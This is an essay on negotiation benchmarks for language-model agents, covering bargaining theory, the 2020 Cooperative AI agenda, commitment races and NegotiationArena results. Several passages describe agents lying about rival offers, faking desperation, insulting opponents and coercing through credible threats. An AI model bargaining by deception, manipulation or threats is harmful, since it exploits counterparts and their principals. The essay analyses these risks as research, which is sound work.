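# Negotiation benchmarks for language-model agents and the worry about bargaining power

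## Surplus, outside options and bargaining power

Negotiation benchmarks have language models bargain with each other or with a simulated counterpart, and score the deals they reach. Researchers have built such tests since 2023, and companies have begun to use the same kind of software for real purchasing. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) cites Walmart, which uses agents from the firm Pactum to negotiate minor contracts with thousands of suppliers, and an experiment at the AI company Anthropic in which employees' agents traded the employees' own belongings. Benchmark scores usually record how often a model wins or how much of the gain it takes. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed a research programme with a different aim, helping people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. Whether the benchmarks serve that aim depends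 on what their scores measure. Judging this requires some bargaining theory, most of which can be explained with a single sale.

### How two agents negotiate in text

A language model is a program that produces text in response to text. It becomes an agent when developers give it a goal, let its output trigger actions such as sending a message or making an offer, and feed the results back to it. The agent's principal is the person or firm it negotiates for.

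*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) describes an arena of this kind. Each agent starts with a system prompt, standing instructions that contain its role, a description of the item, a price limit, a formula for its payoff and a list of tools. The seller posts a listing price, the buyer replies, and they alternate for at most ten rounds. On each turn, the model writes private reasoning that its counterpart never sees, then issues up to three commands. These can send a chat message, make a formal offer, accept or reject the other side's offer, look up past prices, or quit. The negotiation ends when either side accepts or quits, or when the rounds run out.

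Separating formal offers from chat makes it clear what has been offered, so a program can score thousands of negotiations without a human reader. If a seller says in chat that similar items go for 45, that might be an offer, a hint or a comment on the market, and nobody can compute a payoff from it.

In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), both agents submit a number and a free-form message in every round, and both get zero if they reach no deal in time. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), the buyer's prompt defines its payoff as its limit minus the price, or zero without a deal, regardless of what the seller gains. The buyer may not reveal that limit in its messages.

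### One sale

Suppose a seller has an item that cost 40, and a buyer values it at 60. These two numbers are the parties' reservation prices: the worst price at which each still prefers a deal to no deal. The difference, 20, is the surplus, the total gain that a deal creates. (In most benchmarks neither side knows the other's reservation price.)

At a price of 50, the seller and the buyer each gain 10. At 41, the seller gains 1 and the buyer gains 19. The total surplus is 20 at both prices, so a buyer's agent that talks the price down from 50 to 41 only moves 9 from the seller to the buyer, which economists call a pure transfer. A party's surplus share is its gain divided by the total surplus, so the buyer's share rises from 50% to 95%.

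A deal is individually rational if it leaves neither party worse off than having no deal, which here means any price from 40 to 60. At 38 the seller loses 2, and at 65 the buyer loses 5. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between models, and the weakest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of cases, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and none for the strongest.

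A deal is Pareto-efficient if no change to it would help one party without hurting the other. Every price between 40 and 60 is efficient, including 41, because any change that helps the seller costs the buyer the same amount. Walking away is inefficient, since a deal at 50 would make both better off. Even a price of 38, at which the seller would do better with no deal, is efficient, because raising the price would hurt the buyer. Efficiency is therefore a weak requirement for a deal over a single price, and it does not test fairness.

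Bargaining over how to divide a fixed surplus is distributive. In integrative bargaining, the parties enlarge the surplus by trading things they value differently, as when one gives the other a pen worth 1 to its owner and 10 to the recipient.

### An offer from someone else

If another buyer now makes the seller a firm offer of 46, that offer becomes the seller's outside option, which is what the seller gets if the present negotiation fails. The seller's reservation price rises to 46, and the surplus falls to 14, the gap between 46 and 60. An even split gives each side 7, at a price of 53. The buyer pays 3 more than before, even though neither the item nor its value to the buyer has changed.

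That is the textbook calculation, and there is a good objection to it. In *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, Muthoo (2000) describes a house sale with the same structure. The seller would take £50,000, the buyer would pay £70,000, and the two, being equally patient, settle at £60,000. Muthoo argues that a rival offer of £59,000 would not change the price, because the buyer knows the seller would be foolish to leave for £59,000 when £60,000 is on the table. Only an outside offer above £60,000 raises the price, and then the buyer just has to match it. By this reasoning, the offer of 46 leaves the price of the 40/60 sale at 50. An offer of 56 would raise it to 56, whereas splitting the remaining surplus would give 58.

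Some laboratory evidence supports Muthoo. In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) compared the two predictions. The prediction that outside options matter only if a bargainer would really leave performed well against the conventional one.

The figure of 53 can still be right, depending on how talks end. Muthoo also considers negotiations that may collapse through nobody's choice, for example because the housing market suddenly moves. Each party's fallback after such a collapse affects the price, because both must take into account that they might end up there. If the seller's 46 is a fallback of that kind, 53 is the natural prediction. An arena that cuts agents off after ten rounds is arguably closer to this case than to one in which a party freely decides to leave. On either view, dealing with this buyer rather than the rival creates only 14, and the disagreement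 is over how that 14 is divided.

### Where bargaining power comes from

Bargaining power is whatever lets a party obtain a larger share of the surplus. The most commonly mentioned source is the outside option, which differs from the others because it changes the size of the surplus. In the deal at 53, the seller gets 7 of 14, or half, when the surplus is measured from the outside option. The same seller gets 13 of 20, or 65%, when it is measured from the original cost of 40. A benchmark that scores surplus share therefore has to specify the baseline, because the same price can produce two different scores.

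Patience affects how the surplus is split, because the party that minds delay less can wait longer for a better offer. In Muthoo's house sale, a buyer desperate for somewhere to live pays a seller in no hurry about £69,000, the equivalent of 59 in the 40/60 sale. Backus and colleagues studied more than 25 million eBay negotiations and, as Bergemann and colleagues report, found that more patient buyers got lower prices.

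A software agent's patience can be set partly through its prompt. Liang and Xu gave each agent a discount factor, which determines how much value a deal loses with each round of delay. Among the factors their experiment varied, the discount factors accounted for 90% of the variation in how the agents divided the surplus. A principal can therefore have an agent bargain patiently even when delay hurts the principal badly. The effect may well be weaker in the field, however, because both agents in the experiment knew both discount factors. A real counterpart could not see the other side's prompt and would have little reason to trust a claim of patience.

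Information also gives an agent bargaining power. A buyer who learns that the seller's limit is 40 can offer 41 and refuse to go higher, which is why the buyer's prompt in *TERMS-Bench* is so strict about keeping limits secret. Agents can also reveal their limits through their behavior. Bergemann and colleagues observe that buyers who concede quickly show at once how much they are willing to pay.

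Much of what remains is skill, which includes knowing where to open, how fast to concede, what to say and when to stop. Economists long treated it as a vague residual called "bargaining ability", and benchmarks try to isolate it. Bergemann and colleagues had each of five models play both roles against every model, including itself, and all 25 pairings negotiated over the same 600 listings. With limits, fallbacks and instructions held equal, a difference in surplus share between two models has to come from how they bargain.

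Muthoo adds commitment, which is hard to classify as either skill or circumstance. In an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, union leaders stir up their members to demand $2, so that the leaders would lose their jobs if they returned with $1.60. Being unable to back down strengthens their position, because an employer who sees this may pay the $2. If both sides commit to incompatible demands, they will probably deadlock and lose the whole surplus.

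### The Nash bargaining solution

John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) gave the standard formula for where a bargain should settle. Nash assumed two highly rational people with equal bargaining skill and full knowledge of each other's preferences, and set conditions that a solution should meet. The parties should not settle on a deal if another would make both better off. If their positions are symmetrical, they should gain equally. If they would choose some deal from a wide range of options, they should still choose it when some of the other options are removed. Nash proved that only one outcome meets these conditions, the one that maximises the product of the two parties' gains.

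Later economists relaxed the assumption of equal skill by attaching weights. The weighted solution is the deal that maximises

(s − s₀)^w × (b − b₀)^(1 − w)

Here s is what the seller gets under the deal and s₀ is what the seller has without one, and b and b₀ are the same quantities for the buyer. The exponent w, between 0 and 1, is the seller's weight, and the buyer's weight is 1 − w.

In the 40/60 sale at price p, the seller ends up with p instead of an item worth 40, and the buyer ends up with 60 − p instead of nothing. The expression becomes (p − 40)^w × (60 − p)^(1 − w). Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives w/(p − 40) = (1 − w)/(60 − p), so p = 40 + 20w. The seller gets the fallback value of 40 plus a fraction w of the surplus of 20.

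Equal weights put the price at 50. If the seller's weight is only 0.25, the price is 45, and the seller gains 5 while the buyer gains 15. If the outside offer of 46 replaces the cost, the formula becomes p = 46 + 14w, which gives 53 with equal weights and 49.50 with a seller's weight of 0.25. An outside offer can therefore make up for most of what the seller loses from a low weight.

Some weights follow from facts about the parties. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) analyses a game of alternating offers in which each side discounts the future. As the gap between offers shrinks, each side's weight becomes proportional to one divided by its discount rate. If the seller's discount rate is 3% a round and the buyer's is 1%, the weights are one to three and the price is about 45. The model adds any risk that talks collapse by accident to both discount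 rates, which brings the weights closer together. With a 7% chance of collapse each round, and no outside offers, the rates become 10% and 8% and the price rises to about 49.

Weights that come from skill cannot be derived this way. Any price between 40 and 60 matches some weight (41 matches a seller's weight of 0.05), so a weight calculated from the price describes the result but does not explain it.

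Equal weights are at least a sensible reference point for people. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), human bargainers with a possible price range of $225,000 to $235,000 reliably settled around $230,000, even when they could exchange only numbers. The language-model buyers in the same numbers-only test all opened at the bottom of the range.

Whether the midpoint is also the best outcome depends on how one combines the two parties' gains. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) describes three welfare functions, which are rules for turning both gains into one score. The utilitarian rule takes the sum of the gains, the egalitarian rule takes the smaller gain, and the Nash rule takes the product.

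| Outcome | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Sum | Smaller gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Price 41 | 1 | 19 | 20 | 1 | 19 |
| Price 45 | 5 | 15 | 20 | 5 | 75 |
| Price 50 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 100 |
| Price 53 | 13 | 7 | 20 | 7 | 91 |

If joint welfare is the sum, and a unit of money is worth the same to both parties, every deal in the table is equally good. A buyer's agent that gets 41 instead of 50 has added nothing to joint welfare by that rule, and has reduced it by the other two.

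The choice of rule can also decide whether there is a deal at all. Stastny and colleagues worry about principals who train their agents separately, each with its own idea of a fair outcome. They showed that in simple games such agents often fail to cooperate, and that agents able to switch between norms do better, although making cooperation more robust also makes an agent easier to exploit. The sale with the outside offer could fail in the same way. A seller's agent that measures gains from the rival's offer of 46 will hold out for 53, and a buyer's agent that measures them from the cost of 40 will pay no more than 50. If neither gives way, the seller takes the 46, the buyer gets nothing, and the surplus of 14 is lost.

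## What the 2020 agenda asks for and warns about

Dafoe and colleagues wrote *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* for a December 2020 workshop at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. Seven of the eight authors worked at the AI company DeepMind. They wanted to start a field, and they defined it narrowly because they feared its name would soon be used for neighbouring ideas such as trustworthy or beneficial AI. They defined cooperative AI as research that tries to help individuals, human or machine, "find ways to improve their joint welfare".

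### Joint welfare between principals

The definition separates the field from AI alignment, the effort to make an AI system want what its operators intend. Dafoe and colleagues call alignment a "vertical" problem, because the human has authority over the machine. They call their own problem "horizontal", since the researcher takes the preferences of several principals as given and asks how well the principals do together. A buyer's agent may be perfectly aligned with its buyer and still walk away from a sale that would have benefited both sides. Dafoe and colleagues thought alignment researchers gave too little attention to bargaining, credible communication, trust and commitment.

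The 2020 agenda discusses negotiation twice in its account of the abilities that cooperation needs. The discussion of communication calls negotiation an "important mixed-motive setting", meaning that the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. It describes automated systems that look for agreement by reasoning over possible deals, or by changing an offer in ways that help both sides. The discussion of institutions treats a bargaining platform as something to design, and raises the question of which designs "yield high social welfare".

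A footnote in the 2020 agenda comes close to giving a test for cooperation: the parties cooperate when they take a mutually beneficial set of actions although a worse outcome for them was possible. If a seller has a cost of 40 and a buyer values the item at 60, a sale at any price between the two passes, because the parties could have failed to reach a deal. By this test, an agent cooperates when it closes the sale, and talking the price down from 50 to 41 makes it neither more nor less cooperative.

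### Away from zero-sum games

A game is zero-sum if whatever one player gains the other loses. Many of AI's most famous successes before 2020 came in such games, including chess, Go and two-player poker, and Dafoe and colleagues thought machine learning had relied on them too heavily. To check, they used keywords to sort papers on multi-agent problems into common interest, mixed motives and conflict, then counted how often each discipline cited each group. Around 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) papers went to work on conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent research. They describe the keyword method as rough, but the gap is wide.

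Pure conflict is also rare among possible games. A standard classification of two-player games with two options each contains 144 distinct games, and in the vast majority the players share some interests.

The 2020 agenda argued that agents cannot learn to cooperate by playing two-player zero-sum games. It did not dismiss research on these games, since other researchers later used counterfactual regret minimisation, an algorithm developed for poker, to improve agents in mixed-motive settings. But it expected the new field to turn towards social dilemmas, in which each party does better by acting selfishly although all would do better if everybody cooperated.

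A lower price helps the buyer at the seller's expense, but both lose if they fail to trade, so haggling is not zero-sum. A scoring rule can remove this common interest, as the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld explains in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* (2026). If organisers rank contestants against the opponents they play, a contestant benefits whenever an opponent does badly, and may accept a small loss to inflict a large one. With only two contestants, Oesterheld notes, the contest becomes fully zero-sum. Suppose two agents play out the 40/60 sale and the one with the larger gain wins. At a price of 51 the seller gains 11 and the buyer 9, so the buyer's agent loses the match. If it walked away, it would earn a draw, but its principal would lose the gain of 9.

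### The individual and the planner

Dafoe and colleagues describe two perspectives a researcher can take on cooperation. A researcher taking the individual perspective tries to achieve one party's goals in a cooperative setting, usually by improving that party's skills. A researcher taking the planner perspective tries to promote some notion of social welfare for a whole population, usually through rules and institutions. Dafoe and colleagues consider both useful and do not rank them.

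A benchmark that measures how much a model won for its principal takes the individual perspective, which the agenda includes. But the agenda calls for a competent individual to do more than push for its own share. Such an agent probably has to consider the whole group's options to find changes that would bring everyone, itself included, to a Pareto-efficient outcome.

The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research in the field, later combined both perspectives in one definition. In the foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest* (2024), an agent's cooperative intelligence is its ability to achieve its goals "in ways that also promote social welfare". A buyer's agent that closes a deal at 41 has achieved its goal. It has also promoted social welfare if there would otherwise have been no deal, but this is much harder to argue if the two sides would otherwise have agreed on 50.

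### Three downsides

Dafoe and colleagues devote a whole section to the harm their own programme might do, beginning with harm to people outside the cooperating group. Criminals use reputation systems on the darkweb to trust one another, bidders in an auction collude, and firms that let algorithms set prices may collude without any explicit communication. The paper points out that societies forbid much cooperation for this reason, including the sharing of answers in examinations. Joint welfare has the same limitation as a goal for negotiating agents, because it counts only the parties to the negotiation. Two agents could strike a deal that suits both of their principals at the expense of a third party.

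The next downside is coercion, which the agenda defines as efforts to get something from another "through threats or the use of force". Almost every skill the agenda calls for is dual-use, meaning it can help an agent cooperate but also deceive, manipulate or coerce. Understanding what others want also means understanding where they are vulnerable. To communicate well where interests conflict, an agent must learn to send messages that others take as honest, and it can use the same skill to deceive them. An agent that can bind itself to a promise can also bind itself to a threat. The agenda adds that cooperation at least benefits those who cooperate, while coercion does not guarantee a benefit even to the parties involved.

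The remaining downside is that cooperation often depends on coercion and competition. A contract works because each side accepts punishment if it breaks the terms. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Back-fire Risks*, a unit of a course for newcomers, makes the same point about social norms, which cannot function unless agents can punish those who break them. Competition can also help agents learn, because an agent that trains against rivals faces opponents that improve as it does. Dafoe and colleagues think that strong competition between groups may be a valuable way to learn cooperative skills, but they concede that researchers may struggle to train those skills without also making agents better at coercing and competing. This makes it harder to use the agenda as an argument against competitive arenas, because a negotiation tournament might be one of the places where agents learn to cooperate.

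### What the text supports about one side's gain

The agenda is commonly read as asking researchers to raise joint welfare rather than one side's advantage. The phrase "bargaining power" does not appear in its main text. The nearest passage is in the discussion of coercion, where Dafoe and colleagues warn that greater coercive skill may bring an "(undeserved) transfer in value" to the more skilled party.

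People commonly read that passage too broadly. It concerns threats and force, but an agent can move a price from 50 to 41 without either, by waiting longer or knowing more. The authors also object to how the transfer happens, because it exposes society to harm and to illegitimate force. The brackets around "undeserved" leave it unclear whether they think such a transfer is wrong in itself or only when the winner has no claim to the money.

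The 2020 agenda defines cooperative AI as research that aims to raise joint welfare. Because cooperation requires mutual benefit, winning a larger share of a fixed surplus is not progress in the agenda's sense. The agenda's call to turn research away from zero-sum games is consistent with this. But none of this implies an objection to helping one side do well, which is what the individual perspective usually involves. The agenda also takes each party's preferences as given, including a preference for paying less.

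How much harm a tough bargainer does depends on how one measures joint welfare, and the 2020 agenda overstates how clear that measure is. It calls the problem of improving joint welfare, for any given situation and set of agents, "relatively well defined and unambiguous". A year later, Stastny and colleagues, who included both Dafoe and Jesse Clifton, argued that the mixed-motive environments researchers usually study have one cooperative outcome that every agent can accept, while many real situations have several efficient outcomes and the parties disagree over which to choose. In a price negotiation, for example, the utilitarian rule rates a price of 41 as highly as one of 50, but the egalitarian and Nash rules do not. The 2020 agenda lists fairness and Nash's solution as research topics without choosing a rule, so it doesn't supply the premise needed for a blanket objection to one-sided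 deals. All three rules count a deal lost through hard bargaining as a loss, so one can object to lost deals without choosing among the rules.

### Why the authors expected the benefits to win

After listing the dangers, Dafoe and colleagues hypothesize that if many parties become much better at cooperating, welfare will, on balance, tend to rise widely. They give three arguments for this view.

One argument is that greater cooperation, by definition, directly benefits those who cooperate and harms outsiders only as a further effect. If the gains in competence are widely spread, the direct benefits will plausibly outweigh the harm, though the authors say this depends on the social context and call it an open question. The argument applies only to skills that benefit everyone involved, so it does not support a negotiating skill whose only known effect is to win a larger share. Someone must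 first show that the skill benefits all parties.

The agenda's second argument matters most for negotiation. It claims that mutual gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, just as two chess players who both train hard will not much change the balance between them. But gains in cooperative skill add up, and each party has a reason to help others become better cooperators. So if research on cooperation unavoidably improves coercion too, the bad effects should largely vanish and the good ones remain. The agenda presents this argument as strongest for skills that merely transfer wealth. For destructive skills it relies on deterrence, observing that nuclear weapons have not brought more destruction because the leaders who hold them have moderated their aggression towards each other.

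Under the weighted Nash formula, gains in bargaining skill cancel out only if they are roughly equal. If both agents in the 40/60 sale improve equally, the seller's weight stays at 0.5 and the price stays at 50. If only the buyer's agent improves and the seller's weight falls to 0.25, the price drops to 45, and nothing offsets the seller's loss of 5. Whether better models bring roughly equal gains is an empirical question. The claim that gains cancel also assumes that two tougher bargainers still reach a deal. If each becomes better at refusing to concede, they may fail to agree, and both would lose their share of the surplus.

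The third argument is historical. Single cells gave way to organisms and tribes to states, and larger cooperative structures seem to have been more effective than small, parasitic ones. This is weaker evidence than the agenda suggests, because a state that absorbs its neighbours has been effective, but its subjects may be no better off.

The 2020 agenda leaves open whether the benefits depend on how power and competence are distributed, and whether some skills favour cooperation over coercion. Cheap talk, meaning messages that bind nobody and don't directly affect payoffs, is one candidate, because an agent can ignore a channel that doesn't benefit it. Commitments that need everyone's consent, such as contracts, may be safer than those one party makes alone. The agenda also proposes test environments that would measure an agent's disposition to coerce rather than how well it bargains.

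### Commitments that improve a bargaining position

In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk in January 2020, Clifton sets out a research agenda for preventing disastrous conflict between very powerful AI systems. One danger Clifton describes is a commitment race, in which AI agents or the people who oversee them may want to commit to carrying out a threat as early as possible, because whoever commits first improves its bargaining position.

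The model is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. In Clifton's version, if both swerve, both get 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, both get −10. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel has won, since the other can only swerve or crash. But both drivers have the same reason to do it, and if they do it at the same moment, they crash. This kind of commitment helps the side that makes it but raises the risk of a large loss for both. Schelling's union leaders run the same risk on a smaller scale.

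A similar pattern appears when only one party can make a threat. In another of Clifton's examples, a target who gives in loses 5 and the threatener gains 5, so the total is unchanged. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2, for a combined loss of 12. Because the threatener would lose 2 by following through, a rational target facing a single threat should refuse, confident that the threat is empty. But if the threatener can commit to following through, the threat becomes believable, so better tools for commitment make extortion more attractive.

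Clifton proposes that an agent commit more carefully, promising to carry out a threat only if the other side rejects a stated split. The split should leave each side better off than it would expect to be in the race. In the game of Chicken above, if neither driver can predict the other, the balanced strategy is to drive on one time in ten. They then crash one time in a hundred, and each gets −0.1 on average. If they can instead divide the range between losing (−1) and winning (1), any split that gives each side between 45% and 55% is better for both. Clifton admits that the scheme is brittle, because it fails if the agents favour different bargaining solutions or estimate the payoffs slightly differently. He suggests committing to a more robust procedure, such as a series of alternating offers.

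Clifton does not want to eliminate commitment, since enforceable contracts seem to have made large gains from trade possible. The law also limits what people may bind themselves to. For example, someone making a threat typically cannot ask to be imprisoned for failing to carry it out. Greater transparency exposes preparations for a threat but also makes the finished threat more convincing. Clifton acknowledges that research on credible commitment, including his own, might make threats more common and more effective.

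### Differential progress

The Cooperative AI Foundation has tried to turn these warnings into a funding policy. It started with a $15 million commitment from the philanthropic funder Macroscopic Ventures. Dafoe and Clifton are trustees, and four more of the 2020 authors are trustees or advisers. Under the heading "Differential Progress", the foundation seeks to favor work on capabilities that raise social welfare in a wide range of environments over work on dual-use capabilities, which are also useful for deceiving, manipulating or disempowering others. The preference is relative, so a project may advance some dual-use skill and still fit the policy if it advances cooperative skill more.

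Clifton and Sammy Martin, then a doctoral student at King's College London, argued for the policy at a seminar in March 2022. According to the abstract in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Directions in Cooperative AI* (2022), skills that help an agent perform well among other agents, even those central to cooperation, "can be detrimental to social welfare". Clifton and Martin also recognized that the policy means little without a way to measure whether progress is differential, and they presented what they called early-stage work on measuring this.

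The Cooperative AI Foundation's advice to grant applicants, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, separates capabilities, what a system can do, from propensities, what it tends to do. It warns that many capabilities are dual-use and favours metrics that distinguish desirable uses from undesirable ones. Most negotiation scores would do badly by that standard, because a buyer's agent that takes 75% of the surplus gets the same score whether it was patient or lied about a rival offer. The guidance also invites research on whether cooperative skills can be developed ahead of harmful ones, and on how differences in ability between agents affect cooperation.

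A member of its staff, who wrote *Cooperative AI: three things that confused me as a beginner*, first thought the 2020 list of capabilities sounded dangerous. The writer still thinks so, but argues that developers outside the field are building these capabilities anyway, and that Cooperative AI should study them and encourage their beneficial uses. Designers of negotiation benchmarks can similarly argue that companies stand to make money from better negotiators and will train them whether or not academics publish scores. This defence is weaker the more published scores speed up that training.

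By 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners were setting firmer limits on what they would fund. The foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) offered grants of up to $1 million for research on the risks from large numbers of interacting agents that belong to different principals. Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* gives the full terms and lists both 2020 agendas among the work it builds on. The funders ruled out projects that mainly raise agents' capabilities, explicitly including general cooperative capabilities, without a clear safety motivation. They also ruled out methods for making individual agents more cooperative if the researchers test the agents only singly or in pairs, as most negotiation arenas do.

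The funders also exclude technical work on disparities in who can deploy agents of different ability, which they regard as related to safety between agents but as a separate agenda. This is a reasonable way to keep the call focused, but it means that a large fund in this field leaves aside whether skill will spread fairly evenly, which the cancelling claim depends on.

### An argument against the benchmarks

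Taken together, these warnings suggest an argument that negotiation benchmarks work against the aim of the 2020 agenda:

1. The benchmarks score one side's gain and not the total.
2. What raises one side's gain does not reliably raise the total.
3. Measuring a skill leads to training it.
4. The resulting gains in skill will be uneven, so they will not cancel out.

The argument depends on all four claims. If they are true, the benchmarks help developers build agents that take more from weaker counterparts, without making negotiation as a whole more valuable.

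The claim about scores is the easiest to check, because benchmark designers publish what they count, but it is also the easiest to overstate. An agent usually has to close a deal to gain anything, so a score based on one side's gain still rewards agreement to some degree, while a score that records only which side did better may not reward it.

The claim about one side's gain and the total is supported by theory, in Clifton's commitment races and in the pure transfer of a price from 50 to 41, and indirectly by some experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* (2026) reports tests in which recent models consistently acted selfishly in one-off social dilemmas, whether or not they reasoned at length first. It also cites a finding by Li and Shirado (2025) that models optimised for stronger reasoning cooperate less. But a social dilemma has no offers and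 no binding agreement, and a skilled negotiator might raise the total by finding trades that a clumsy one would miss. However, four of the 2020 authors and two colleagues argued in a *Nature* commentary, summarised in the University of Waterloo's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021), that cooperative intelligence is unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research.

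The 2020 agenda gives a reason to expect that public negotiation benchmarks will influence how developers train agents. Dafoe and colleagues asked for environments that make cooperative skills measurable and give agents "suitable feedback for learning", and they expected researchers to train agents in them. An arena that computes a payoff after every negotiation provides such feedback, whatever skill the payoff rewards. The influence could still be weak if developers train their negotiators on private data and ignore the public benchmarks.

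The claim about uneven gains contradicts the authors' most important reply to their own worries. Uneven gains would still matter if, as they could answer, better models soon become cheap and widely available and any advantage is brief. A large company and a small supplier rarely buy the same agent at the same time, and even a brief advantage is profitable if the company uses it in thousands of negotiations at once.

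## Win rate as a score

The simplest way to score a negotiation is to name a winner. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) did this in NegotiationArena, an open-source platform on which language models bargain with each other. Of the common scores, win rate is the most open to the criticism that benchmarks ignore the two sides' combined gain, since it also ignores how much the winner gained.

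### Three games and a message format

In the resource exchange game, one agent starts with 25 units of X and 5 of Y, and the other with 5 of X and 25 of Y. Each aims to maximise its total resources. In the ultimatum game, one agent holds $100 and must agree with the other on how to split it, or both get nothing. The classic version allows a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, but NegotiationArena lets the players make counteroffers for several rounds. In the third game, the 40/60 sale, the seller knows only the cost of 40 and the buyer knows only the limit of 60.

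Each agent writes its turn in labelled fields. It first restates its name, resources and goal, because the researchers found that models otherwise invented resources they did not have. It then adds private reasoning, an answer to the last offer, a message and a proposed trade. A program removes the private fields and passes the rest to the other agent. The game ends when an agent writes ACCEPT in the answer field. The program also stops any game in which an agent ignores the format.

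This makes the arena partly a test of following instructions. Bianchi and colleagues left out Llama 2 70B because it could not keep to the rules, and they reworked their prompts until the Claude models made fewer errors. The four remaining models were OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 2 and Claude 2.1. Since moving first might help or hurt, every pair played 60 negotiations in each order.

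### What counts as a win

Bianchi and colleagues report two scores, average payoff and win rate. An agent wins if it ends up with more than the other agent. In the sale, the seller wins if the price is above 50 and the buyer wins if it is below 50. The win rate leaves out ties, which include both even splits and failed deals.

Suppose two agents each play ten games over $100. Agent A closes four deals at 60/40 in its own favour and loses the other six. Agent B splits the money evenly all ten times.

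| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Deals closed | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Win rate in decided games | 100% | none, as no game is decided |
| Agent's average payoff | 24 | 50 |
| Counterpart's average payoff | 16 | 50 |
| Average total for the pair | 40 | 100 |

A has a perfect win rate, and B has no score. Yet A's principal earns less than half as much as B's, and A's counterparts earn even less. An agent that closed all ten deals at 49/51 would have a win rate of zero but earn its principal twice as much as A did.

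If each tie counts as half a win, as in chess tournaments, B gets a score but still ranks behind A. A's four wins and six ties earn 7 points out of 10, while B's ten ties earn 5. Average payoff correctly puts B ahead because a lost deal counts as zero. NegotiationArena reports both win rate and average payoff, so readers can see where the rankings differ.

### What the 2024 tournament found

The four models and their ranking are long out of date, but the gap between win rate and average payoff is still informative. When Claude 2 moved first in the ultimatum game, it won 97% of decided games against GPT-3.5 and 98% against Claude 2.1, but its average payoff was about $21 lower against GPT-3.5 ($49.70 versus $70.60). Bianchi and colleagues link the lower payoffs to failed deals, which were more common when the second player was a GPT model.

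In the sale, GPT-4 was the best buyer. It paid an average of 41 across sellers, which gave it 19 of the 20 in surplus. Most pairs settled below 50, so models generally did better as buyers than as sellers. The four models got similar prices as sellers.

Moving first had a large effect, but its direction depended on the game. The first player in the ultimatum game won between 77% and 100% of decided games, depending on the pairing. In the resource exchange, the second player usually won, except when that player was GPT-3.5. A model's win rate therefore means little unless the model has played both positions equally often.

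Opening offers seem to explain part of this. In a separate set of 100 sales between GPT-4 agents, the seller's opening price and the final price correlated at 0.716. The agents also tended to split the difference, making each new offer close to the average of the last two. An extreme opening helps against such an opponent, since a buyer who answers an asking price of 70 with 20 instead of 30 moves the halfway point from 50 to 45. In the ultimatum game, the Claude models often opened by offering about $10 and tended to earn more than the GPT models, which mostly offered about $50.

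The resource exchange allows no joint gains as the researchers score it. The two players hold 60 units in total before and after any trade, so one can gain only what the other loses. Two careful agents would trade one for one or not at all, and tie either way. GPT-4 often offered uneven trades instead, such as 10 X for 3 Y to "diversify my portfolio". If the players wanted variety, such a trade could help both, but it counts as a loss of 7 for GPT-4.

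Bianchi and colleagues suggest that this habit explains why win rate and average payoff rank GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 in opposite orders. When moving second, GPT-4 won 76% of decided games against Claude 2.1, and Claude 2.1 won 72% against GPT-4. But Claude 2.1 gained 2.45 units on average in the second position, while GPT-4 gained 1.38. Both gaps are uncertain. With at most 60 decided games in each direction, the four-point gap in win rate amounts to two or three games, and the margins of error on the payoffs overlap.

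Some wins came from confusion. In one ultimatum game GPT-4 offered an even split, and GPT-3.5, which had no money, replied that each should give the other $50. GPT-4 explained the mistake and raised its offer to $60. GPT-3.5 made another impossible proposal, GPT-4 raised its offer to $70, and GPT-3.5 accepted. Under the arena's rule, this is a clear win for GPT-3.5. Bianchi and colleagues consider GPT-4's behavior a weakness, since an ideal negotiator should "take advantage of other agent's failure and extract a better outcome". This reflects the individual perspective on negotiation, in which the other side's mistakes are opportunities.

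In another variant of the sale, the item was worth 60 to the seller and only 40 to the buyer. Any sale loses the pair 20 in total, so the right result is no deal. The models traded anyway, at prices above 40 in every pairing. A win rate would still count one agent as the winner of each of these sales, and it would exclude any game in which the agents sensibly walked away.

### Begging and insults

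Bianchi and colleagues then tested whether giving an agent a persona, an instruction to act out a character, could improve its results. The first player was an ordinary GPT-4, and the second was GPT-4 with one of two personas. The "desperate" agent had to fake desperation and beg. The "cunning" agent had to be sly, and to insult and humiliate its opponent. Each version played 80 games of each type.

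Pretending to be desperate raised an agent's payoffs by 20% against the standard GPT-4. The desperate and cunning personas both raised the win rate in all three games. The change was largest in the ultimatum game, where an ordinary second player almost never got more than $50. With the cunning prompt, the second player won 82% of decided games.

Yet the cunning agent's average payoff was about $49, much the same as the ordinary agent's. It won bigger shares when it got a deal, but in other games the two sides failed to agree or ran out of time, and both got nothing.

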